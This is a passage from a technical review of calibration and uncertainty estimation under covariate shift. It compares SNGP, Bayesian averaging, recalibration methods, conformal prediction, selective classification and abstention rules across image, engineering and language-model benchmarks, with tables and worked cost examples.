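| | SNGP | 80.3% / 55.3% | 0.030 / 0.060 | 1.10 / 2.77 |
| | Ensemble | 82.5% / 57.6% | 0.041 / 0.146 | 0.97 / 3.00 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.2% / 40.5% | 0.032 / 0.103 | 1.35 / 4.63 |
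| | SNGP | 76.1% / 41.1% | 0.013 / 0.045 | 1.34 / 4.37 |
| | Ensemble | 77.9% / 44.9% | 0.017 / 0.047 | 1.24 / 4.07 |

SNGP improved the predicted probabilities and hardly changed the accuracy. The improvement is largest on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 80% on clean images to 55% on corrupted ones. If all the calibration error is overconfidence, the ordinary network's average confidence fell only from 91% to 81%, while SNGP's fell from 83% to 61%.

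The ensemble was more accurate on all three datasets but required ten times the computation. Its higher accuracy gave it a lower log loss than SNGP on corrupted ImageNet images, although the two were about equally well calibrated. Combining the methods in an ensemble of ten SNGP networks gave the lowest log loss on every set of corrupted images, with 0.85 bits on CIFAR-10, 2.53 on CIFAR-100 and 4.00 on ImageNet.

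A comparison with Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100 suggests that lower confidence on all images explains at most part of SNGP's gain. On clean images the two methods were nearly identical, with 80% accuracy, a log loss of 1.10 bits and a calibration error of 0.03. On corrupted images both were right about 55% of the time, but the calibration error rose to 0.136 for dropout and only to 0.060 for SNGP, and the log loss was 3.17 bits for dropout and 2.77 for SNGP. Nothing in the clean results would have predicted this difference, which matches what Ovadia and colleagues had found. On ImageNet, however, dropout had the lower log loss on corrupted images, 4.27 bits against 4.37 for SNGP.

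Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence for distance awareness, meaning that uncertainty should grow with distance from the training data, but their own tests of partial versions of SNGP weaken this interpretation. SNGP uses spectral normalisation to prevent feature collapse, yet a Gaussian process layer without it achieved 95% of the full method's reduction in log loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 83% on ImageNet and all of it on CIFAR-100. Spectral normalisation mattered much more in a test with requests to a chatbot, some of which concerned none of its 150 services. The calibration error was 0.024 for an ordinary language model, 0.075 with the Gaussian process layer alone and 0.014 with both changes. However, the requests outside the 150 services had no correct label among the known ones, so they are a different problem from covariate shift.

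### When Bayesian averaging loses accuracy

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution over its weights, updates it on the training data to obtain a posterior, and averages the predictions of many networks drawn from that posterior. When several explanations fit the training data, the sampled networks should disagree, which should make the average more cautious. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that this average can do much worse than a single network.

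Most Bayesian methods for neural networks only roughly approximate the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample from it. They compared the averaged predictions of the sampled networks with those of a network using the single most probable setting of the weights, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. Finding the MAP solution amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average was 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP network. On the most strongly pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP network.

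Further tests used smaller networks and a wider range of shifts. On MNIST digits with altered brightness or added fog, one Bayesian network did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ten MAP networks stayed above 90% accuracy. When convolutional networks trained on MNIST were tested on house numbers, the Bayesian average was almost 20 percentage points less accurate than the MAP network. The Bayesian average did comparatively well on rotated, scaled or shifted digits. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on another set of photographs, it beat the MAP network but not the ensemble.

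The corners of MNIST images are always black, so those pixels are zero in every training image, and the training data contain no information about the weights that multiply them. The MAP solution sets these weights to zero, their most probable value under the prior, whereas each network in the Bayesian average has random values drawn from the prior. If noise then brightens the corners, these random weights pass it on to the rest of each sampled network. Izmailov and colleagues used a prior with standard deviation 0.1 for MNIST, so 100 corner pixels with a value of 1 would change the input to a hidden unit by a random amount with standard deviation 1.

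The same happens in any direction in which the training inputs don't vary. Suppose every training input satisfies

c₁x₁ + … + c_m x_m = c₀,

and the first layer's weights w and bias b have independent normal priors with equal variance. Then for each hidden unit, the combination

c₁w₁ + … + c_m w_m − c₀b

The combination (with the constants scaled so that their squares add up to 1) has the same distribution after training as before. The MAP solution sets this combination to zero, so moving a test input in that direction does not change its predictions. For convolutional networks, the condition applies to the small patches of the image that the first layer processes.

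The other conservative methods only flatten the probabilities, but random weights can also change the predicted label, depending on where they enter the model. Suppose the log-odds of disease are 2 max(0, z) − 1, where z is a blood reading plus w times a field that is 0 for every adult in the training data. For an adult with a reading of 0, the probability of disease is 0.27. A child has the same reading but a value of 3 in the extra field. The MAP solution has w = 0 and again gives 0.27. Averaging over a standard normal prior on w instead gives 0.55, which changes the predicted label, because negative values of w leave the prediction at 0.27 while positive values raise it, often close to 1. If the noise were added directly to the log-odds, it would be symmetric, and the average could approach 0.5 but never cross it.

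Izmailov and colleagues note that models linear in their parameters are largely safe for this reason. SNGP trains its hidden layers in the ordinary way and treats only its last layer's weights as uncertain, so it avoids the noise in the early layers. Deep ensembles also avoid it because each member is approximately a MAP solution. Some rough approximations to Bayesian averaging therefore do better under shift than the accurate version.

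Two measurements support the explanation. In directions where the training images hardly varied, the sampled weights followed their prior distribution almost exactly, and the MAP weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average but not of the MAP network, while noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both similarly. Very small training sets cause the same problem even without shift, because more directions happen to be constant. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian average was 53% accurate and the MAP network 66%, but with 1,000 digits both reached 90%.

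#### Priors that follow the data

The first remedy that Izmailov and colleagues propose is a prior, called EmpCov, that allows large weights only where the training inputs vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the first-layer weights have the prior

N(0, αΣ + εI),

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance σ², the weights have variance ασ² + ε, which is close to zero if the inputs are constant there. On several tests this brought the Bayesian average level with the ensemble, though it remained less accurate than the MAP network on images with altered contrast.

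A second prior, meant for corruptions whose average isn't zero, limits the sum of the weights in each convolutional filter. Adding the same amount to every pixel changes a filter's output by that amount times the sum of its weights, so a sum near zero makes the filter insensitive to the change. This prior further improved convolutional networks on MNIST, where EmpCov alone had helped little.

EmpCov assumes that a direction absent from the training data is irrelevant. That holds for noise in the corner of a digit image, but it could be badly wrong for a measurement that matters only in children if the training data cover only adults. EmpCov also doesn't protect against misleading features that vary in the training data. When Izmailov and colleagues added ten pixels that perfectly predicted the label to the training digits, then removed them at test time, EmpCov was no real help. Among convolutional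 networks in that experiment, the Bayesian average with a standard prior beat the single MAP network, with 64% accuracy against 49% and a log loss of 1.91 bits against 3.18.

Averaged over the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the smaller Bayesian networks had better log loss and calibration than the MAP network, even though they were less accurate on many corruptions. Under the strongest pixelation and impulse noise, they were worse than the MAP network on all three measures. Their probabilities were also much worse than the ensemble's under strong corruption. The counterexample therefore mainly concerns this way of producing caution, which distorts the features that both the label and the confidence depend on.

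### Recalibration with unlabelled test inputs

Unlabelled inputs from the new distribution make it possible to adjust the confidence of an existing classifier. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, work out when such an adjustment is necessary. Write s for the probabilities that the classifier outputs. Its calibration is the same in training and use exactly when

E_p[p(y | x) | s] = E_q[p(y | x) | s]

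for every label y and output s. In words, the inputs that receive a given output must have the same average label probabilities under both distributions.

In the two-region example, suppose the rule is right for 99% of adults and 60% of children, and the classifier assigns a confidence of 0.98 to every patient. It is right for 98% of patients at the training hospital but only 79.5% at the clinic, so it is calibrated at the hospital and overconfident at the clinic. A classifier that assigns 0.99 to adults and 0.60 to children is calibrated at both. Covariate shift damages calibration only when the classifier assigns the same confidence to groups of inputs on which its accuracy differs, and the mix of those groups changes.

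Covariate shift can make a model underconfident as well as overconfident. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, constructed an example in which predictions between 0.7 and 0.8 were calibrated on the training distribution, where 70–80% of the inputs receiving them belonged to the positive class. Among the shifted inputs with such predictions, nearly 100% did, so moving the predictions toward 0.5 would have made them worse. Pampari and Ermon propose choosing the temperature, or the settings of any other recalibration method, by minimising the importance-weighted loss on held-out training data. Temperature scaling has only one parameter to estimate, but importance weighting still requires the training distribution to cover the shifted inputs, and the weights can give the estimate high variance.

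Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, combine weighted temperature scaling with features trained to make training and test inputs hard to tell apart. They tested it on three collections of digits (handwritten MNIST and USPS, and SVHN house numbers) and on photographs of 31 kinds of office object from different sources. The table gives the accuracy of the ordinary network and the calibration error of each method. The last column is a calculation for a classifier that keeps the ordinary network's labels but states chance-level confidence, which is 1/10 for digits and 1/31 for office objects:

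| Training → test | Accuracy | Ordinary | Temperature scaling | Weighted scaling | Weighting and features | Chance-level confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 53% | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| MNIST → USPS | 77% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 66% | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 30% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| DSLR camera → Amazon photos | 30% | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

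Weighting alone gave by far the largest gain from USPS to MNIST, but did worse than plain temperature scaling in both shifts away from MNIST. From MNIST to SVHN, its result also varied widely between runs. In that shift, nearly all the training digits had weights close to zero, so the temperature depended on a few examples whose weights were hard to estimate. In the last row, temperature scaling made the network far more overconfident. An error of 0.66 at 30% accuracy implies an average confidence of about 96%. The temperature was chosen using only 74 held-out camera images.

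Chance-level confidence would have been better calibrated than the ordinary network in the two shifts with 30% accuracy and worse in the other three. The combined method did better than chance-level confidence in all five. It used unlabelled test images, which most of the conservative methods do not need, but its results show how much information would have been lost by predicting chance level for every image.

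#### The expectation consistency loss

Dong and colleagues turn their condition into a loss that a network can minimise during training, in four steps:

1. Train an additional output layer on the labelled data to estimate p(y | x).
2. Group the training and test inputs by the main classifier's output.
3. In each group, compare the average estimate for training inputs with the average for test inputs.
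4. Add up the differences, weighting each group by its share of the test inputs, and add the total to the ordinary log loss.

The method needs no density ratio, so it avoids very large weights. However, the extra output layer learns only from training labels. If that layer gives children the same 0.99 as adults, the averages agree and the loss is zero, even if the rule is right for only 60% of children.

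The experiments include Wang and colleagues' deep version of the robust classifier, whose confidence follows the density ratio. It is the closest thing in the comparison to output that is conservative by design. These are the calibration errors for a small convolutional network tested on one digit collection and trained on the other two:

| Test collection | Ordinary | Temperature scaling | Importance weighting | Density-ratio confidence | Expectation consistency | Calibrated with test labels |
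|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.269 | 0.223 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| USPS | 0.229 | 0.227 | 0.218 | 0.155 | 0.081 | 0.015 |
| SVHN | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.637 | 0.237 | 0.215 | 0.010 |

Density-ratio confidence achieved 95% of the new loss's reduction on SVHN, half on USPS and about a quarter on MNIST. With two larger networks, the SVHN figures were 89% and 92%. Conservative output thus came closest to the best method under the largest shift. SVHN differs most from its training data because it consists of photographs of house numbers, while the other two collections are handwritten.

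The new loss raised or lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Its calibration error on SVHN was still about twenty times that of a network calibrated with labelled test images, so labelling a modest number of test images might help more than choosing between these methods.

### Language models fine-tuned on one set of questions

Xie, Tang and colleagues (October 2026) report in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that calibration is best early in training and gets worse later, while accuracy improves only slightly. Their method keeps a copy of the early model and penalises the final model for moving too far from the copy's predictions and from the way the copy's features group the classes. This preserves uncertainty about examples that were difficult for the early model, but the method doesn't measure how far a new input is from the training data.

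Llama3-8B was fine-tuned on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested on three other question sets. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the new method had a calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.25 for ordinary fine-tuning, and an accuracy of 73%, compared with 72%. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the new method reduced calibration error from 0.18 to 0.09 but also reduced accuracy from 80% to 78%.

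The shift seems to have caused little of the ordinary model's overconfidence. Its calibration error on ARC-Challenge was 0.17 even when Xie and colleagues fine-tuned it on questions from that same set. On SciQ, a set of science questions, its error was 0.06 after fine-tuning on SciQ and 0.07 after fine-tuning on ARC-Easy. The new method was more sensitive to the shift, with an error on ARC-Challenge of 0.04 without it and 0.09 with it. A high calibration error on shifted questions can therefore reflect their difficulty rather than the shift, and separating the two requires comparison with a model trained on questions from the same set.

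### Intervals beyond the range of engineering data

Another benchmark from October 2026, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026), includes tests well outside the training data. The methods it tests predict a number, such as the strength of concrete, with an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. It uses seven datasets and three levels of shift. At the first level, training and test data come from the same distribution. At the second, they overlap but in different proportions. At the third, five datasets require extrapolation, for example from concrete up to 28 days old to older concrete, and the other two change the relation between inputs and outcome.

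The table shows how often the intervals contained the true value for five of the methods. Width is the average width of the interval as a share of the target's full range:

| Method | No shift | Overlapping shift | Hard shift | Width under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Gaussian process, adjusted on held-out data | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
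| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Boosted trees (NGBoost) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

A wide interval in regression plays roughly the same role as a chance-level probability in classification. The Gaussian processes, whose intervals widen away from the training data, had the best coverage under hard shift, but their intervals were more than half as wide as the target's range. On a ship-engine dataset, the standard Gaussian process covered every test value with intervals twice as wide as the target's range. Lawal and colleagues call these intervals correct but useless.

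Coverage, like calibration, can improve while predictions become less informative. Lawal and colleagues therefore also used the Winkler score, a proper scoring rule for intervals. For a 95% interval, the score is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the interval misses the true value. Under hard shift, they found no consistent difference in this score among the 11 methods that always give an interval (a twelfth may abstain). The cautious methods therefore had no clear lead, though seven datasets are too few to rule out a real difference.

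On a building-heating dataset, extrapolation worked better than caution. Heating demand rises with the area of glass, and the test buildings had more glass than any in training. In one run, their average demand was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre. The ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5, while the forest repeated the 22.8 it had learned at the edge of the data. The Gaussian process reverted toward its overall average and predicted 21.9.

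The amount of caution also depended on the Gaussian process's kernel, which determines how quickly uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The training data were not enough to settle which kernel to use. Replacing the default kernel with the one that did best on held-out training data lowered coverage from 1.00 to 0.80 on the ship engines and raised it from 0.08 to 0.48 on the buildings. Across methods and datasets, improvements from tuning on the training distribution predicted improvements under overlapping shift but not under hard shift.

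### How far the test images are from the training data

These engineering results differ from the image results partly because the test data lie in different places. On the corrupted images in Liu and colleagues' tests, the ordinary network was still right 79% of the time with ten classes, 55% with 100 and 41% with 1,000. Its log loss was far below that of a uniform prediction in every case:

| Corrupted images | Ordinary network, bits | SNGP, bits | Uniform prediction, bits |
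|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 1.07 | 3.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.84 | 2.77 | 6.64 |
| ImageNet | 4.63 | 4.37 | 9.97 |

Predicting chance level on all of these images would have given more than twice the ordinary network's log loss on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. SNGP did well because it lowered its confidence only moderately. Izmailov and colleagues similarly argue of their own counter-case that a good uncertainty estimate should not express near-total ignorance about an image that is only slightly unusual and still easy to recognise. Corruptions are also designed to preserve the label, so they cannot include the case the worst-case argument is meant to guard against, in which the learned rule points to the wrong label.

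The shift from handwritten digits to house numbers (SVHN) comes closer to that case. One of the larger networks in Dong and colleagues' experiments had a calibration error of 0.81 on SVHN. If all of this was overconfidence, the network was right at most 19% of the time and its average confidence was at least 81%. If it also spread the remaining probability evenly over the other digits, its log loss was at least 5.5 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for a uniform prediction. Image benchmarks rarely include results this far from the training data, and calibration error alone is only indirect evidence of whether chance-level predictions would have had lower log loss.

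## When the classifier may abstain

All of these benchmarks require an answer for every input. In practice, a classifier can often pass a case to someone else, such as a specialist who examines the patient. A classifier with this option is called a selective classifier, and its confidence can change what happens to a patient even if the top-ranked label stays the same.

Suppose a wrong answer costs e, abstaining costs a and a right answer costs nothing. If the top label has probability s, answering costs (1 − s)e on average, so it is cheaper than abstaining when

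s > 1 − a/e.

If a wrong diagnosis costs 50 and a referral costs 10, the confidence threshold for diagnosing is 0.8. In the two-region example, a classifier with 0.99 confidence for every patient diagnoses every child, while the robust bias-aware classifier, whose confidence for children is about 0.53, refers every child. Diagnosing costs an average of 20 per child if the adult rule is right for 60% of children, and 2.5 if it is right for 95%. Referring every child therefore halves the cost in the first case and quadruples it in the second.

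Whether the classifier abstains also depends on the choice of chance level. A two-class classifier that falls back to 50/50 refers every patient far from the training data. One that falls back to class frequencies of 90/10 gives all of these patients the common label, because its confidence of 0.9 is above the threshold.

Some systems instead abstain on a fixed share of inputs, such as the 10% with the lowest confidence. Only the order of the confidences then matters, so lowering them all without changing their order has no effect on which inputs the system rejects.

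### A worst-case rule for answering

A developer may not trust the classifier's confidence at all, and know only that using the classifier costs at most 1 on average over the training distribution. Write c(x) for the unknown average cost of using it on input x, and π(x) for the probability that the system uses it there. The expected cost on the test distribution is

a E_q[1 − π(x)] + E_q[π(x) c(x)].

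Now let an adversary choose c(x), subject to E_p[c(x)] ≤ 1. Raising c(x) by one unit uses up p(x) of this budget and adds π(x)q(x) to the expected cost. The adversary therefore spends the whole budget where π(x)q(x)/p(x) is largest. If d is that largest value, the second term is at most d, and the developer should answer as often as this limit allows:

π(x) = min(1, d p(x)/q(x)).

Segovia-Martín and colleagues' double weighting uses the same expression to flatten probabilities, but here it sets how often the system answers. Increasing d by a small amount adds that amount to the worst-case loss, but also subtracts a times that amount, multiplied by the training probability of the inputs that the system does not yet always answer. The best d is the smallest one for which this probability is at most 1/a.

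With an error cost of 50, a training error rate of at most 2% keeps the average training cost within 1. The abstention cost is 10, so d should increase until the system always answers at least 90% of training inputs. This happens at d = 0.51, where it answers for every adult. The remaining 2% of the training data are children, and the system answers for 0.04 × 0.51, or about 2%, of them.

The table gives the average cost per patient at the clinic. The rule is right for 99% of adults in the two middle columns, and the last column is the worst case that the training error allows:

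| Policy | Rule right for 60% of children | Rule right for 95% of children | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for everyone | 10.25 | 1.50 | 25.00 |
| Answer for adults only | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.51 |
| Answer for adults and 2% of children | 5.35 | 5.17 | 5.41 |
| Always abstain | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Answering for a few children slightly improves the worst case because it avoids some referrals without giving the adversary a more harmful option. However, it means choosing at random which children get a diagnosis from a classifier that nobody has tested on them. If a rule uses every prediction with some probability, however unfamiliar the input, the adversarial model may be leaving something out.

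The derivation also assumes that the developer can predict the test distribution accurately, that losses add up across inputs, and that the system's answers don't affect which inputs come next. It uses a guarantee for only one distribution, although a classifier may have performed well on several.

The system can also abstain needlessly when an irrelevant feature shifts. If each record includes its date, for example, every new record has a date that never occurs in training. The training density is then zero everywhere in the test data, and the system abstains on everything. Removing the date solves this problem, but a shift in any other irrelevant feature, such as the brand of a scanner, causes a milder version of it.

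### Guarantees under arbitrary shift

The labels can help determine which differences between training and test inputs matter. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove guarantees for any training and test distributions, even ones that don't overlap. The guarantees require the option to abstain and a set of unlabelled test inputs. If the classifier can't abstain, nothing limits its errors on inputs far from the training data. Without the test inputs, an adversary could find a single mistake and repeat it throughout the test set.

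Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a rule h to the labelled training data.
2. Search the same family of rules for one that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. Reject all inputs on which the two rules disagree, and repeat the search until it finds no such rule.

The true rule is assumed to belong to the family, so the search always considers it. When the search ends, h therefore gives an answer that differs from the true rule's on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs. Rejectron also rejects few inputs that resemble the training data, because every rule it uses agrees with h on that data.

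With n labelled training inputs and n unlabelled test inputs, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. At most 2ε* of test inputs get a wrong answer, and Rejectron rejects at most ε* of inputs from the training distribution, where

ε* = √(8v ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Here v is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family is. The family of rules that diagnose disease whenever a blood reading exceeds some threshold has v = 1. For that family and δ = 0.05, ε* is 9.4% with 10,000 examples and 1.1% with a million.

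The guarantee doesn't put a fixed limit on rejections at test time, since some test sets should be rejected. In the two-region example, the density ratio (test over training) is at most 25, so an ε* of 1.1% still lets Rejectron reject 27% of the clinic's patients, which could include more than half of the children. But it rejects children only if the candidate rules disagree about them. Similarly, new dates cause no rejections if no rule in the family uses the date.

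The main weakness is the assumption of noise-free labels. If even the best rule in the family is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η, which is around 10% for η = 1%.

In 2021, Kalai and Kanade, in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, improved on these results by giving abstention a fixed cost. Simply abstaining wherever two rules that fit the training data disagree can mean abstaining on every test input, even without a shift. Their method instead chooses where to abstain so as to minimise the worst-case cost over all rules that fit the training labels. If an error costs 1 and abstaining costs a, the expected cost is at most

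a D_k + 2vk log₂(3n)/n

for every k ≥ 1, where D_k adds up the amounts by which q(x) exceeds k p(x).

In the two-region example, D₁ is 0.48 and D₂₅ is zero. For the family of threshold rules, with 10,000 noise-free examples and the clinic's costs, the bound is 4.95 per patient when k is 1 and 3.72 when k is 25. With a million examples, the bound for k = 25 falls to 0.05. The density-ratio rule would still refer 98% of children, no matter how many examples there were, because it ignores what can be learned about them from the labels.

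Both algorithms rely on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule in the family. Finding that rule is computationally intractable for many simple families, and the guarantees no longer apply when neural networks are used to approximate the subroutine.

### Returning every label

Conformal prediction lets a classifier abstain partially by returning a set of labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It scores each example in a held-out calibration set by how poorly the true label fits the classifier's prediction, for instance as 1 minus the probability the classifier gives that label. For a new input, the set contains every label that scores no higher than the 90th percentile of these scores. The percentile calculation includes one extra score of infinity in place of the new input's unknown score.

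Covariate shift breaks this guarantee because the calibration examples no longer represent the test inputs. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee by weighting each score by the ratio of test density to training density. The infinite score gets the new input's weight. If that weight is more than 10% of the total, the 90th percentile is infinite and the set contains every label. Like a chance-level prediction, such a set carries no information and can't be confidently wrong.

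With 98 adults and two children in the calibration set, a new child has 25 of the total weight of 125, or 20%, so every child gets both labels, whatever the classifier predicts. With 1,000 calibration records, 20 of them children, the share falls to 2.4%, and the labels depend on how often the classifier was right on those records. Suppose its confidence is always 0.99. If it is right for 19 of the 20 children, every new patient gets a single label. If it is right for only 12, every patient gets both labels, even the adults, because the constant confidence doesn't distinguish them from children.

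Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on a regression task, using intervals instead of sets of labels to predict the noise of aircraft wing sections. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% of the time under an artificial shift. Weighting with the exact density ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between trials because the weights reduced the effective sample size. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that correct coverage requires an exact or well-approximated density ratio, which is hard to obtain when the input has many dimensions.

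Coverage is an average, so even a model with correct coverage can fail on part of the population. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has memorised 90% of a population and learned nothing about the rest. It can reach 90% coverage by covering everyone it has memorised and no one else. The paper uses a small labelled sample from the new distribution to train a second model, which predicts where the first is likely to be wrong. This method needs no density ratio, and its prediction sets can grow where the first model is unreliable.

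### Networks that predict rewards

A network may also learn to abstain without a separate rule. Kang and colleagues found that networks tend to revert to the best constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs, and they used this tendency in a selective classification task. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. They trained one network to predict the reward for each action and had it choose the action with the highest prediction. A standard classifier, trained with log loss, chose the action most likely to be the best.

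On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the best constant prediction for the reward of naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. For abstaining it is 0, so a network that reverts to these values will abstain. The standard classifier instead reverts to the class frequencies. Abstaining is never the best action in its training data, because naming the correct class always earns more, so nothing in its training encourages it to give abstaining any probability.

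The results on four image datasets matched this reasoning. As the shift grew, the reward network abstained more often, while the standard classifier almost never did. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward network increasingly outperformed the classifier on shifted ones. It came fairly close to an "oracle" that used labelled test images to calibrate its confidence.

If a label has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is 5p − 4, which is positive when p exceeds 0.8. A standard classifier with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would therefore also abstain as its predictions approached 10% per class. Kang and colleagues gave such a threshold only to the oracle. Their experiment shows that the loss and the decision rule must make the default cautious, but it does not show that predicting rewards is better than thresholding probabilities.

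The network also doesn't have to revert completely before it abstains. If its probability for the top label is 0.99 on familiar images, it starts to abstain once that probability has moved 21% of the way to 0.1. If the penalty for a wrong label were much smaller, say 0.1 points, a random guess would earn 0.01 points on average, so the network would answer even after reverting completely.

### Which images to set aside

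Choi and colleagues also tested their confidence minimisation method on selective classification. The extra set for this task consists of held-out training images that the network misclassified, so the method needs no data from the new distribution. They used four kinds of shifted images: corrupted CIFAR-10 images, birds on backgrounds that no longer match their species (Waterbirds), tissue samples from new hospitals (Camelyon17) and satellite images from later years (FMoW). The table gives the accuracy in percent on all shifted images, then on the most confident 90%:

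| Shifted images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Confidence minimisation | Ensemble of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.6 / 61.9 | 59.4 / 64.1 | 57.2 / 61.8 |
| Waterbirds | 85.9 / 89.0 | 86.5 / 89.5 | 85.0 / 88.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 72.8 / 75.4 | 78.7 / 82.5 | 71.8 / 74.0 |
| FMoW | 51.8 / 56.0 | 51.9 / 56.2 | 55.0 / 58.6 |

Under shift, confidence minimisation did better than fine-tuning on all four datasets, though only barely on FMoW. Most of the advantage had little to do with abstaining. On Camelyon17, the method led by 7.1 points on the most confident 90% of images and by 5.9 points on all images. On CIFAR-10, the leads were 2.2 and 1.8 points. The method's confidence was still a useful guide, since it would have misclassified about 83% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images it set aside. Without a shift, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better on three of the four datasets at the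 same rate of abstention.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found that abstention stopped helping under stronger shifts. They tested 16 image encoders on four collections of satellite and aerial images, to which they added synthetic clouds, sensor noise or motion blur. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud. The gain from dropping the least confident 10% of predictions shrank to about zero, and for a few encoders dropping them lowered accuracy slightly.

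Part of this is arithmetic, since at 15% accuracy even a system that dropped only wrong answers would reach only 17%. But a measure that covers every possible rate of abstention also got worse, rising from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under moderate cloud. The measure is zero when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

Abstaining on a tenth of answers is too little when 85% are wrong. Given the clinic's costs, the system should abstain on nearly every image, which requires its confidence to fall on nearly all of them. Confidence didn't fall far enough. Calibration errors under the heaviest cloud ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, almost always because of overconfidence.

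Encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images had features that changed less under corruption than those of encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs, and they made more than twice as many confident errors on the images whose features changed most. This resembles feature collapse, since a classifier can't lower its confidence in response to a change that barely affects its features. Lehmann and colleagues stress that the evidence is only correlational.

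They also tried a Gaussian process as the output layer. It roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. This isn't a full test of conservative output, because they used a linear kernel after another kernel gave unstable results. Similarity under a linear kernel doesn't decrease with distance, so the model lacks the property that moves SNGP's predictions toward chance level.

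### Abstention in language models

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a customer's message. They wanted at most 10% of the answers given to be wrong. They set each abstention threshold on held-out data, then tested it on nine shifted datasets with three training runs each, which makes 27 tests per model. Some of the shifts changed the class frequencies or the list of options, so the results aren't only about covariate shift. The table shows how many tests exceeded the 10% target:

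| Abstention rule | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 15 | 5 |
| Learned score from several signs of uncertainty | 5 | 3 |
| Conformal set with a single label | 14 | 9 |

In addition to the highest probability, the learned score uses the number of options and the gap between the top two. The conformal rule did badly partly because it controls how often its prediction set contains the right label, not the error rate among single answers.

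Distance from the training data predicted errors poorly. A score based on distance alone ranked wrong answers above right ones 54% of the time for the smaller model and 50% for the larger (chance is 50%). Adding distance to the other signals made the system exceed its targets more often. Saeed and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs often led to wrong answers in some datasets but were easy in others, while some questions that looked familiar got confident wrong answers. Both models are small by current standards, but the finding raises doubts about any method that relies on distance alone to decide when to be cautious.

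On two datasets with many options, 30–60% of the smaller model's answers were wrong even among the 5% it was most confident about. No confidence threshold could have kept the error rate below 10% while letting the model answer a useful share of the inputs.

### The cost of abstaining too often

A system can meet any error target by never answering. When Saeed and colleagues lowered the target to 5%, their full system answered none of the shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger. It never exceeded the target, but they call this result vacuous. The calibration sets were so small that a threshold could pass only if its observed error rate was below about 2–3%.

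At the 10% target, the full system with the larger model answered 60% of shifted inputs and got 6.2% of those wrong. Without abstention, the model was wrong on about 20%. If we treat these averages as a single dataset and apply the clinic's costs, the selective system costs about 5.9 per input, compared with about 10 for either answering everything or never answering. But if an error costs less than about 2.5 times as much as abstaining, answering everything is cheaper than using the selective system.

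The burden of abstention may fall entirely on one group. In the two-region example, the density-ratio rule refers 98% of children and no adults. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an uneven distribution of abstentions can itself be harmful, and they note that collecting more diverse training data is sometimes better, even if it costs more.

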